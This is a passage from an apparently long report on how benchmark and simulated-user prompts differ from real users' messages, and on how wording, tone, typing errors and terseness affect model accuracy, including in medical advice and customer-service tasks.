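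The method also requires every kind of prompt in the target to occur in the source, as Shi and colleagues state explicitly. If the test contained no terse prompts, their weight would be 0.7 divided by zero, which is undefined. The measured failure rate would be 2%, but the real rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the model never failed on terse prompts, to 70.6%, if it always failed on them. *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) notes that you generally can't learn about one dataset from another when the two have nothing in common and no other link between them is known.

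Running the same test again doesn't fill the gap either. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty where a benchmark has no questions, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the improvement. The same reasoning applies to wording. A developer who fixed a model's handling of terse messages would see no change in a test made up entirely of full sentences.

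Adding even a modest number of terse prompts therefore helps more than enlarging the rest of the test. The terse prompts don't have to make up 70% of the test, because weighting the results can correct the proportions.

### Text first written for people

The formula shows when a mismatch matters but not what causes it. Test writers may differ from users in who they are, whom they are addressing, what they are trying to do, or when they wrote.

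The addressee changes when text that people wrote for other people is used to test a model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 38.2% used human exams or other existing sources. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable for a person, so the exam is a weak test of how a model handles awkward numbers, such as those in a user's invoices.

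Exam writers differ from users in whom they address and why, so we can't tell from exams which difference matters more. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. It compares questions about climate change that people asked language models, questions that people posted on Reddit, and questions from ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks.

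People asked models and other people about much the same topics, with a similarity of at least 85% between any two of the collections, and mostly wanted the same forms of answer. But as much as 60% of the benchmark consisted of looking up facts, about 40 percentage points more than among users' questions to models. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. These differences remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at questions about atmospheric science, so the benchmark's narrow choice of topics does not fully explain them.

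In this field, then, the questioner's purpose seems to matter more than whether a person or a machine will answer. But Liu and colleagues measured the content of the questions, not their wording, and someone might ask a forum and a chatbot about the same carbon tax in quite different language. Liu and colleagues also relied on a language model to label the questions and looked at only one family of benchmarks.

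Most test writers, in any case, know that they are addressing a machine. In the review by Bean and colleagues, the most common source of test items was the researchers themselves, who wrote items by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks. (Many benchmarks drew on several sources.)

Knowing that the listener is a machine cannot by itself make testers write differently from users. If it makes everyone write more tersely, test prompts and users' messages both become terser. Testers and users could still have different ideas of what the machine can do, since a researcher may know its abilities much better than a casual user does.

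### What the writer wants

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, write that the most fundamental difference among collections of questions is why people wrote the questions. Some people want information they don't have, while others know the answer and want to find out whether the reader does. People in the first group often ask ambiguous questions and rarely offer a choice of answers. They also avoid questions that they expect the system to fail on. According to Rogers and colleagues, users of search engines ask few complicated questions because they don't think a search engine can handle them, whereas a tester may look for exactly those questions.

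A tester's aim can strongly shape the language people use, as in VQA, a collection of more than 750,000 questions about pictures. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) reprints the instructions given to the people who wrote the questions. The instructions told the writers that the researchers had built a smart robot and that their task was to "stump this smart robot" with questions any human could easily answer, so the writers were well aware that they were addressing a machine.

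One purpose of VQA was to help people with impaired sight. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) collected questions from blind people who had photographed something they wanted to know about. Their questions were sometimes incomplete and often conversational. They nearly always began with "what", which allows a wider range of answers than "how many" or "is it". In 21% of cases, the answer required reading text in the picture. Models of the time did poorly on these questions, particularly those that involved reading, so both conditions for a wrong measurement were present.

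The blind users and the VQA writers differed in more than purpose. The blind users spoke their questions, couldn't see the pictures, and often took poor photographs. They may also have had a human reader in mind, because people answered many of the questions sent to the original VizWiz app. But the VQA writers knew they were addressing a machine, and this clearly did not make them write like the people the machine was supposed to help.

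Other testers wrote oddly because they were following instructions. For Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases, 11 computer science students wrote 20 to 50 questions per database to cover certain patterns in the query language SQL. None of them needed the information, and some of their questions read like translations of SQL. For MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about travel and restaurants, participants had to follow a script. One wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues think most people would just say "Chinese restaurant".

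de Vries and colleagues list five common ways in which benchmarks depart from real use: synthetic language, artificial tasks, writers who are not prospective users, scripts, and single questions in place of conversations. Writers who don't believe they are addressing a machine are not on the list. They agree that people adjust their language to a machine, but they doubted that people could easily be convinced they were talking to one when a hidden person took so long to reply, and chose not to count this as a fault.

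The wish to test a model can also shape supposedly real conversations. The LMSYS-Chat-1M dataset contains a million conversations from a site where people could try out different models. According to *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), most of the site's users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to test the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, with hostile and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. A developer who treated this dataset as ordinary traffic would overestimate how often ordinary users attack a model.

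A writer's purpose distorts a measurement only by changing the prompts they write. Rogers and colleagues cite a question about which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree. It comes from a test, but a prospective student could have asked it in the same words. The model would receive the same input either way, so the writer's reason for asking does not affect f.

### Different users and later dates

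Real users' messages can also be a poor guide if they come from other users or an earlier period. The share of ChatGPT requests written as fragments, for instance, roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. A test built from real 2023 messages would have had too few fragments by 2025, even though the messages were written for the right purpose and to the right addressee.

The quality of a model's responses can change what users ask for next. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for two models that draft emails. Both produce usable drafts for 90% of routine requests, but the newer model's are more often excellent. For difficult requests, the newer model produces usable drafts 70% of the time and the older one 30%. In this example, users who get an excellent draft try something difficult next, those who get a usable but not excellent one make another routine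 request, and those who get an unusable one leave.

Of 100 people who start with a routine request to the newer model, 80 move on to a difficult one, compared with 10 for the older model. The newer model's success rate in the second round is therefore 72.2%, against 83.3% for the older one. Averaged over both rounds, the newer model scores about 81% and the older one about 87%. The newer model is at least as good at both kinds of task but looks worse in live use, because its users trust it with harder work.

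A benchmark that gave both models the same prompts would favour the newer one, and it would be the better guide for choosing between them. The live figures are right for a company that wants to know how many failures its users will see. Li recommends reporting the mix of prompts and the success rate on each kind of task alongside the average. The example also means that traffic shares from an old model may be the wrong weights for its successor.

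Seegmiller and Preum ran a large experiment on differences between users and periods. They divided WildChat's opening messages by month, place and type of user (how early people had joined and how much they wrote). They created 192 settings, each pairing training messages with test messages from a later month, another place or another type of user. They trained 81 models by fine-tuning three base models on each of 27 sets of messages and the replies from OpenAI's models.

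Each setting compared a model trained on another group's messages with a model trained on the target group's messages. Both answered the same 100 prompts from the target group, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or called a tie. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the model trained on the other group's messages lost.

| What differed from the target group | Lost | Won | Tied |
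|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The average loss rate was 73%, which Seegmiller and Preum call a large drop in performance. Loss rate does not measure accuracy, because a model can lose every comparison by giving answers that are correct but slightly less detailed than its rival's. It can also lose half its comparisons to an equally good rival, so the result for time, 44% lost and 37% won, is a fairly small disadvantage.

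The size of the shift doesn't explain the pattern well. Types of user differed least in their prompts, with an average similarity of 0.61 on a scale where random samples scored 0.96. Messages from different months differed more, yet their loss rate was only half the rate for types of user. One likely reason is that the training sets for time overlapped, since the model for the target month was also trained on all the earlier months. Heavy users' repeated templates may also have contributed to the difference. Removing exact duplicates would still leave nearly identical prompts in both the training and test sets, and only the target group's model would benefit from being trained on them.

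Differences in wording were also mixed up with differences in subject and even language. One of the example prompts from Paris is in French, although the experiment was meant to include only English.

The base models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and each learned to follow instructions from only 5,000 or 10,000 examples from a narrow group. The large models that most people use have learned from far more varied material, so a new group of users is less likely to write in ways their training didn't cover. The results are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its customers' messages and then opens the service to new customers.

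Even for such a company, a loss rate doesn't show how wrong a test would be. The formula requires one model's failure rates on two mixes of prompts, but Seegmiller and Preum compared two models on a single mix. A model could fail equally often on its own group's prompts and on everyone else's, and still lose most comparisons with a specialist model.

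## How much a model's answers depend on wording

Unrealistic wording distorts a test only if the model's answers depend on it. Researchers check this by sending a model two versions of the same request and comparing the answers. They have tried changes ranging from added polite phrases to random typing errors.

### Missing facts and chance

Comparing a model's answers to two versions of a prompt shows the effect of wording only if both versions ask for the same thing. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) describes tests of how willing models are to take risks, for example with money. The tests vary the phrasing in ways that include rewording the prompt and leaving out minor details. If a model then chooses differently, the cause could be the new words or the missing detail.

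A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, because models usually choose their words partly at random. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested whether models did better on 280 questions when their standing instructions described a particular profession. Three runs of the comparison showed gains of 1.8, 0 and 0.4 percentage points. Someone who ran it only once might have reported an improvement of nearly two points.

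An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in a polite and a blunt version:

| | Blunt version right | Blunt version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Polite version right** | 75 | 8 |
| **Polite version wrong** | 8 | 9 |

Both versions score 83%, so a developer who wants the overall failure rate can use either. But the model gets 16 questions right in only one version, which matters to the people who ask them. Some of those 16 answers would probably also have changed between two runs of the same version.

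Models vary a great deal in how sensitive they are to the form of a question, and people are not perfectly consistent either. According to *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people who were asked the same personality question twice gave the same answer about 73% of the time. One of the models tested did so 54% of the time and another 99%. When researchers reversed the order of the answer options in a survey question about politics, the share of people choosing a particular answer changed by about 4.4 points. For three models it changed by half a point or less, and for a fourth by 10.6 points.

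### Courtesy and rudeness

Tests of polite and rude prompts have produced conflicting results. Earlier research in English, Chinese and Japanese, summarised in *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025), found that rude prompts generally made models less accurate, but very polite ones didn't necessarily help. The best level of politeness differed between languages.

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) found the opposite with GPT-4o. They wrote 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, each in five tones. The model answered 80.8% correctly when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude.

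That four-point gap amounts to two questions out of 50. It would appear if, with rude prompts, the model got three questions right that it had previously got wrong, and one wrong that it had previously got right. Running the same questions many times gives a more precise average for those questions, but 50 questions are too few to show that rudeness helps in general.

A larger test of GPT-4o found almost no difference between two friendly tones. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked the model 570 questions ten times in each tone. Accuracy averaged 88.63% with flattering prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones, a difference of about one question. Accuracy with the very polite prompts ranged from 87.72% to 89.82% across runs, so chance affected the scores much more than the choice between flattery and politeness did. This comparison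 doesn't test the effect of rudeness.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) may explain some of the disagreement. The researchers found that politeness sometimes helped a model answer a question and sometimes made it do worse, and that it was hard to predict which. If the effect differs from question to question, two small sets of questions can easily give opposite averages.

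Courtesy can also change the meaning of a request. *Mind Your Tone* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, put the tone in a separate opening, such as "Can I request your assistance with this question", which left the question unchanged. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), the courtesy is part of the request. One polite prompt begins "I'd love to hear your thoughts on", which invites an opinion, whereas "Describe" would be a request for facts. A model that answers the two differently may just be following two different requests.

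There is little evidence that courtesy has a large or consistent effect on average accuracy. Even if the four-point difference that Dobariya and Kumar reported between very polite and very rude prompts is real, the resulting error in a benchmark would usually be smaller, because most users are neither very polite nor very rude. By the formula for two kinds of prompt, if the share of very polite prompts were 50 percentage points higher in the test than in real traffic, and the share of very rude prompts 50 points lower, the test would be wrong by two points.

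Courtesy may affect the style of a reply more than its accuracy. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports that prompts without politeness drew replies that were on average more than 14 tokens (about ten words) longer. Models also copy their users' language, so a courteous prompt may get a more courteous reply. The courtesy of the prompts is therefore more likely to distort a test of a model's politeness than a test of its knowledge.

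None of this shows whether politeness affects refusals. Exam questions are unlikely to trigger refusals, so a model could score the same whatever the tone of the prompt and still be more likely to help a polite person with a questionable request.

### Typing errors and medical advice

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the style of a patient's message affects the medical advice a model gives. It used a little over 200 cases. Some were cancer cases that GPT-4 had written, each with a short medical record and a question from the patient. The others were health questions people had posted on Reddit.

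The researchers changed each case in nine ways. Two swapped or removed the patient's gender, and the other seven affected only the style. Four models, including GPT-4 and two variants of Llama 3, answered every version of each case three times. The researchers then used a small Llama model to label whether each answer told patients to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get other clinical resources, and checked the labels by hand.

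To allow for chance, they also ran the original messages again and counted how often the advice changed. They then subtracted this from the changes they saw with altered messages:

extra change = change with a new style − change with the same message run again

The table gives the extra change in advice about managing at home, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column covers only cases that clinicians had answered, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it.

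| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Random typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks for full stops | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

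All the figures are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typing errors. Typing errors therefore made the advice less consistent without clearly pushing it towards managing at home. Lower case changed the advice slightly less often, but most of the extra changes were towards less care. Advice about seeing a clinician or getting other resources changed less, by about three points on average.

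Despite these changes, Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these cases stayed the same, so other changes in the advice must have made up for wrongly telling some patients to stay at home. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would have concluded that style didn't matter. To notice the problem, they would have to count the dangerous mistakes separately or compare the advice for each patient across versions.

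### Did the rewrites keep the meaning?

Of these changes, switching to lower case best separates form from content, because it adds no words and removes no facts, although it may make an abbreviation harder to recognise. The six-point effect is therefore good evidence that these models responded to form alone.

The typing errors also left most of the content intact, but they were unlike ordinary mistakes. A program inserted or replaced letters at random, producing words such as "feWw" and "somekthing". In the published example, 4 of the 30 words (13%) contain an error, a far higher rate than among Hewitt and Beaver's customers. People also tend to hit neighbouring keys or spell words as they sound, and a model will have seen many such mistakes in its training. Ordinary typing errors could therefore have an effect of less than seven points.

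The colourful and uncertain versions had the largest effects, but they are also the most likely to have changed the meaning. A small language model wrote them, with instructions to add exclamations and words such as "really" to the colourful versions and hedges such as "maybe" to the uncertain ones. In one case, a patient with a rash asked whether it was a side effect of treatment. The colourful version contained the question "Is this really a side effect of my treatment", as if someone had already said that it was and the patient doubted it. The uncertain version began "I think I've developed a rash", which makes an obvious symptom sound doubtful.

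Expressed uncertainty can carry information. A patient who is unsure about a symptom may need different advice from one who is sure, and a model that ignored the hedge would sometimes be wrong. To test the effect of wording alone, researchers should hedge the question but state the symptoms with certainty, for example by writing "I'm not sure if I should ask this, but I've developed a rash".

Some evidence suggests that the changes in meaning were not medically important. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* describes follow-up work in which changes of style or tone did not affect clinicians' judgement. If clinicians saw no reason to change the treatment, the models' advice probably should not have changed either.

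### An odd result for diagnosis

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked models to diagnose about 1,300 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Here average accuracy did fall, by about seven points. The models either read a case description or got the facts in conversation with a simulated patient. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount with written descriptions (7.5 points) as in longer conversations (7.6), although Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that conversation makes the problem worse. The difference from the first experiment seems more likely to come from the type of task, since the models had to name a disease rather than advise a patient.

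The losses were also surprisingly similar for such different changes. Every change lowered performance by between 5.2 and 9.1 points, whether it replaced full stops with exclamation marks, added typing errors or swapped the patient's gender. The altered cases may have shared some other difference from the originals, such as how the researchers processed them.

In the conversations, a language model played the patient and described the case in its own simple language. If the typing errors were in the case description, this model may have removed many of them before they reached the model making the diagnosis. The result is therefore weaker evidence about wording than the changes in advice, where the researchers compared the altered messages with repeated runs of the originals.

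All the models in both experiments are much weaker than those of late 2026. The experiments show that how a message is written can affect the medical advice a model gives, but a developer can't use them to estimate how large the effect is in a current model.

### Terse messages

Terseness is harder to test because shortening a message usually removes facts. The patient with the rash wrote that it had appeared on the arms and legs "over the past few days". A typical short version might be "rash arms legs side effect?", which omits when the rash appeared, so a doctor might well answer it differently.

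A tester could shorten the wording and keep the facts, as in "rash on arms + legs, past few days. from treatment or something else?" If the model gives worse advice for this version than for the original, the terse style is responsible, but if its advice gets worse only when the timing is left out, the cause is the missing information. Zhang and Yu did not separate these causes in their terse rewrites.

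Misread wording and missing facts both matter in real use, but they call for different remedies. A model that misreads terse messages needs practice with them, while a model that lacks a fact should ask the user for it. A test that allows only one reply may mark the model's question as a failure even when asking is the best response.

### Dialect and second-language English

Gourabathina and colleagues intended the typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English, among others. Random letters are a poor imitation of second-language writing, in which people may leave out articles, use the wrong tense or translate an expression literally, even when they spell every word correctly. A model could cope with one kind of error and not the other, so these results provide little evidence about how models handle second-language English.

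Dialect raises a different problem, because a model may respond to what the language suggests about the writer. Gourabathina and colleagues cite research in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. A model could understand a message in that dialect and still treat its writer differently. A test of accuracy might miss this, and so might a test that removed spelling errors but used only standard English.

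Their own results for gender suggest how this could happen. They removed the signs of gender from the cases and asked each model to guess whether the patient was male or female. The quality of the advice differed between patients guessed to be male and those guessed to be female. These guesses may have affected the advice. But the models may also have guessed from the illness, and the difference in quality could then arise because some illnesses are harder to give advice on.

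The same change in form can also affect a model's answers more for one group than for another. After the researchers added extra spaces to the messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones. An average over all patients would hide this difference too.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models answer easy questions correctly every time. The Google researchers gave 18 models 544 prompts, grouped into 136 "families" of four. Each family had an original question and three variations that changed the wording, the objects or the layout but kept the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

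The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. A stricter rule gave a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it answered each prompt correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 85.8% under this rule.

The stricter score is about 11 points lower because one mistake in 16 answers fails a family, which would be true even if all four prompts were identical. The drop does not mean that rewording the questions made the models 11 points less accurate, since the single-try score already includes all the variations.

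OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the models, got 97.8% of answers right and passed 92.4% of families, meaning it got all 16 answers in the family right. If its mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), so they must have been concentrated in a few families. Chance alone could produce this score if a few families were especially difficult and the model sometimes answered any of their prompts wrongly.

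A model whose results never varied between attempts could get almost the same score. Suppose it always failed the same 2.2% of prompts, at most one per family. It would then fail 8.8% of families (4 × 2.2%) and pass 91.2%. The differences between variations would fully explain why it failed one prompt in a family and passed the others, but those differences include objects and layout as well as wording.

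The kinds of mistakes suggest that wording played a small part. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A model that miscounts the mugs in a photograph probably wasn't misled by the wording of the question. Wording could have contributed to some of the remaining 27%, but so could chance, and the published scores don't separate the two.

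The questions were also selected to be difficult for models. At least one of five earlier models had failed each original question at least once in four tries. The failure rates therefore don't show how often models get ordinary questions wrong. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, so the questions weren't trivial for people either.

A tester could adapt the exam's 57 text-only families to measure the effect of wording. The tester would write four versions of each question that differ only in wording, and have the model answer each version four times. For comparison, the model would also answer one of the versions 16 times. Both sets would give the model 16 chances to fail each question, so if it passed clearly fewer families with four wordings than with one, the wording would be the reason.

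## Benchmark questions and simulated users compared with real ones

Experiments on wording usually change one feature of a prompt at a time, but benchmark prompts differ from users' messages in several ways at once, and the differences depend on where the prompts came from. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 42.6% reused items from older benchmarks and 31.2% used items generated by language models. Benchmark items also came from exams or were newly written. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

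### What each source does to the wording

Exam writers have to be fair to every candidate, so they supply all the necessary facts at once, ask one clear question and correct the grammar. People who write benchmark questions often produce similarly complete sentences because they are following instructions, as the writers for Spider and MultiWOZ did. Language models also tend to write tidy questions, because developers train them to give thorough, well-organised answers. A benchmark that reuses older questions keeps their wording.

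Chat logs preserve what users typed, but researchers choose which messages to keep. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes WildBench, which contains 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat. Each task has a checklist of about 11 things that a good reply should do. Such a checklist is hard to write for a message whose purpose nobody can work out, so very vague messages are probably underrepresented.

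Researchers sometimes filter out vagueness on purpose. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix problems that people reported in 12 real software projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI had 93 professional developers check, among other things, that each problem description was well specified for a version called SWE-bench Verified. This makes the scores fairer, but developers who use a coding agent don't have their requests checked first.

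### An exam question and a worried message

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) introduced MedQA, a medical benchmark built from professional exams. One of its questions, reprinted in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure at a routine check-up. It names his three medications, gives his pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, and mentions an "end diastolic murmur", an extra heart sound late in the phase when the heart refills. The candidate has to pick the most likely cause from a list.

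A man in this position might write to a chatbot: "had my checkup and dr says i have a heart murmur. im 65 and on bp tablets. is it serious??"

The lower case and missing apostrophe are the least important differences. The user doesn't say when in the heartbeat the murmur occurs, which is a major clue to its cause, and the doctor may never have told him. He gives no list of answers to choose from, and he wants to know whether the murmur is serious, while the exam question is about its cause. A good reply might be to ask him what else the doctor said.

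*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found that users left out context and asked leading questions, which can push a model into agreeing with them.

Models can recover some of the missing facts by asking for them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) found in four studies, with a total of 163 people, that a model's questions could bring out details people might not volunteer or know to share. Participants valued being asked, even when it delayed the answer.

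### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people consult a model. (Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with a health problem at home. Each of 1,298 UK adults received one or two scenarios and had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

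The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave each model the full scenarios directly. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better at choosing care than people without a model, and significantly worse at naming conditions.

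The conversations show where the correct answers were lost. The table gives the share of cases in which the model mentioned at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, the models' success rate fell by about 26 percentage points, from 94.9% to 68.6%, when they had to rely on what participants told them. It fell by at least another 34 points between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. This larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, so better-worded prompts alone would not have prevented it.

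Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. This was little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Naming fewer conditions also gave participants fewer chances to include a correct one.

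It is harder to tell how much of the 26-point loss came from people and how much from models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants later mentioned more symptoms in seven of these, so gaps remained in nine of the 30 conversations (30%). Omissions could therefore account for most of the loss, but a sample of 30 is too small to be sure.

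The models also made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The small difference in wording may have caused this, or the answers may have differed by chance.

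Nothing in the trial suggests that people left out symptoms because they were talking to a machine. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, because they don't know what matters, and doctors learn to ask. The trial had no group that described the scenario to a person, so it can't rule out that people left out more because they were talking to a machine.

Participants worked from a written scenario, and someone with a real headache can answer questions about it that the scenario doesn't cover. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing facts. Exam scores are a poor way to test this, because a model could score above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions while the people using it scored below 20%.

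### The same benchmark questions, asked by users

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar but smaller problem with ordinary benchmark questions. They gave people 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement to answer with a chatbot's help. When they tested the models alone in the usual way, requiring a single letter as the answer, the scores differed from those of people using the models by an average of 21 points. The difference fell to 10 points when they let the models answer in their own words, so much of it came from the answer format rather than from users' wording.

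GPT-4o beat a small Llama model by 25 points when each answered alone. With users, the gap shrank to 5 to 9 points, depending on whether people tried the question themselves first. Users made the questions more ambiguous, but they also caught some of the models' errors, and the weaker model made more errors to catch. People working with a model can therefore sometimes score higher than the model does alone on clean questions.

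### Simulated users

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. The developer tells it to act as a customer with a goal, such as returning an air purifier. It writes an opening message, the model under test replies, and the two take turns until the simulated user ends the conversation.

A well-known test of customer-service agents, τ-bench, works this way. The agent can look up and change records for an imaginary shop or airline. A program then checks whether the final records are correct and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

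Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the easiest simulated user would expect about 22 failures per 100 conversations, but people would experience about 36.

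The simulated customers were more polite than people, gave more information in each message and complained less when the agent made a mistake. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) found even larger differences when people and simulated users asked for help with plans for trips, meals, gifts and learning new skills.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
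| **Customer service (simulated by GPT-4o)** | | |
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| **Planning** | | |
| Average tokens per message | 37 | 178 |
| Polite conversations | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Conversations with a promise to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

In one of Zhou's tasks, the agent asked a customer for a name and postcode. The real person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account and asked again. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same two facts in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. The simulated conversation took three turns, while the real one took eight. The terse wording may have confused the agent, but with only one pair of conversations, the difference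 could be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher success rates to the simulated users' patience and readiness to volunteer facts. This is plausible, but they didn't change these habits one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. The program's check is also a rough measure of success. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of their conversations that failed the check.

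In a small trial, telling a model to behave more like a person didn't make it more similar to people overall. The researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal facts gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But it also began to express uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did, and its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

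Simulated users seem to make some tasks easier and others harder. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of the shopping tasks from τ-bench. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of the first result is expected, because an agent will tend to do better on any further attempt at tasks chosen because it failed them five times.

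The researchers chose equal numbers of tasks at six levels of difficulty, from zero to five successes in five simulated attempts, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. The agent's success rate was 50.6% with white speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American English, so the simulated average was about right for the first group but more than ten points too high for the second. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI, but they didn't test whether dialect features in the messages caused it.

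Results also depend on which model simulates the user. When Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent the same but switched the simulated user from one Claude model to another, the agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### UserLM

Developers train most language models to be helpful assistants, and the models keep some of an assistant's habits when they play users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training a model, UserLM, on the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. For each conversation, GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted without giving the details. UserLM learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far, and to recognise when the user would end the conversation.

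UserLM's messages looked much more human than those of ordinary models playing users. A program that detects AI-written text gave real users' messages an average score of 90% for being human, compared with 80% for UserLM's and 3% for GPT-4o's. Another test measured whether simulated users stayed in their role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know the answer and asked the user for it. UserLM avoided answering its own question 94% of the time, and GPT-4o 39%.

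GPT-4o then worked as the assistant on 65 coding and mathematics tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as a more realistic estimate, but no people did these tasks for comparison.

UserLM may have made the tasks harder in ways that people would not. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in each task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also added its own demands, such as forbidding certain built-in functions, far more often than GPT-4o did (43.8% against 1.1%). Real users do change their requests, but we don't know whether they do it this often. In the customer-service tasks, the agent did worse with UserLM than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to UserLM's difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low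 score with a simulated user therefore doesn't prove that the simulation is realistic.

### Comparing 24 simulated users

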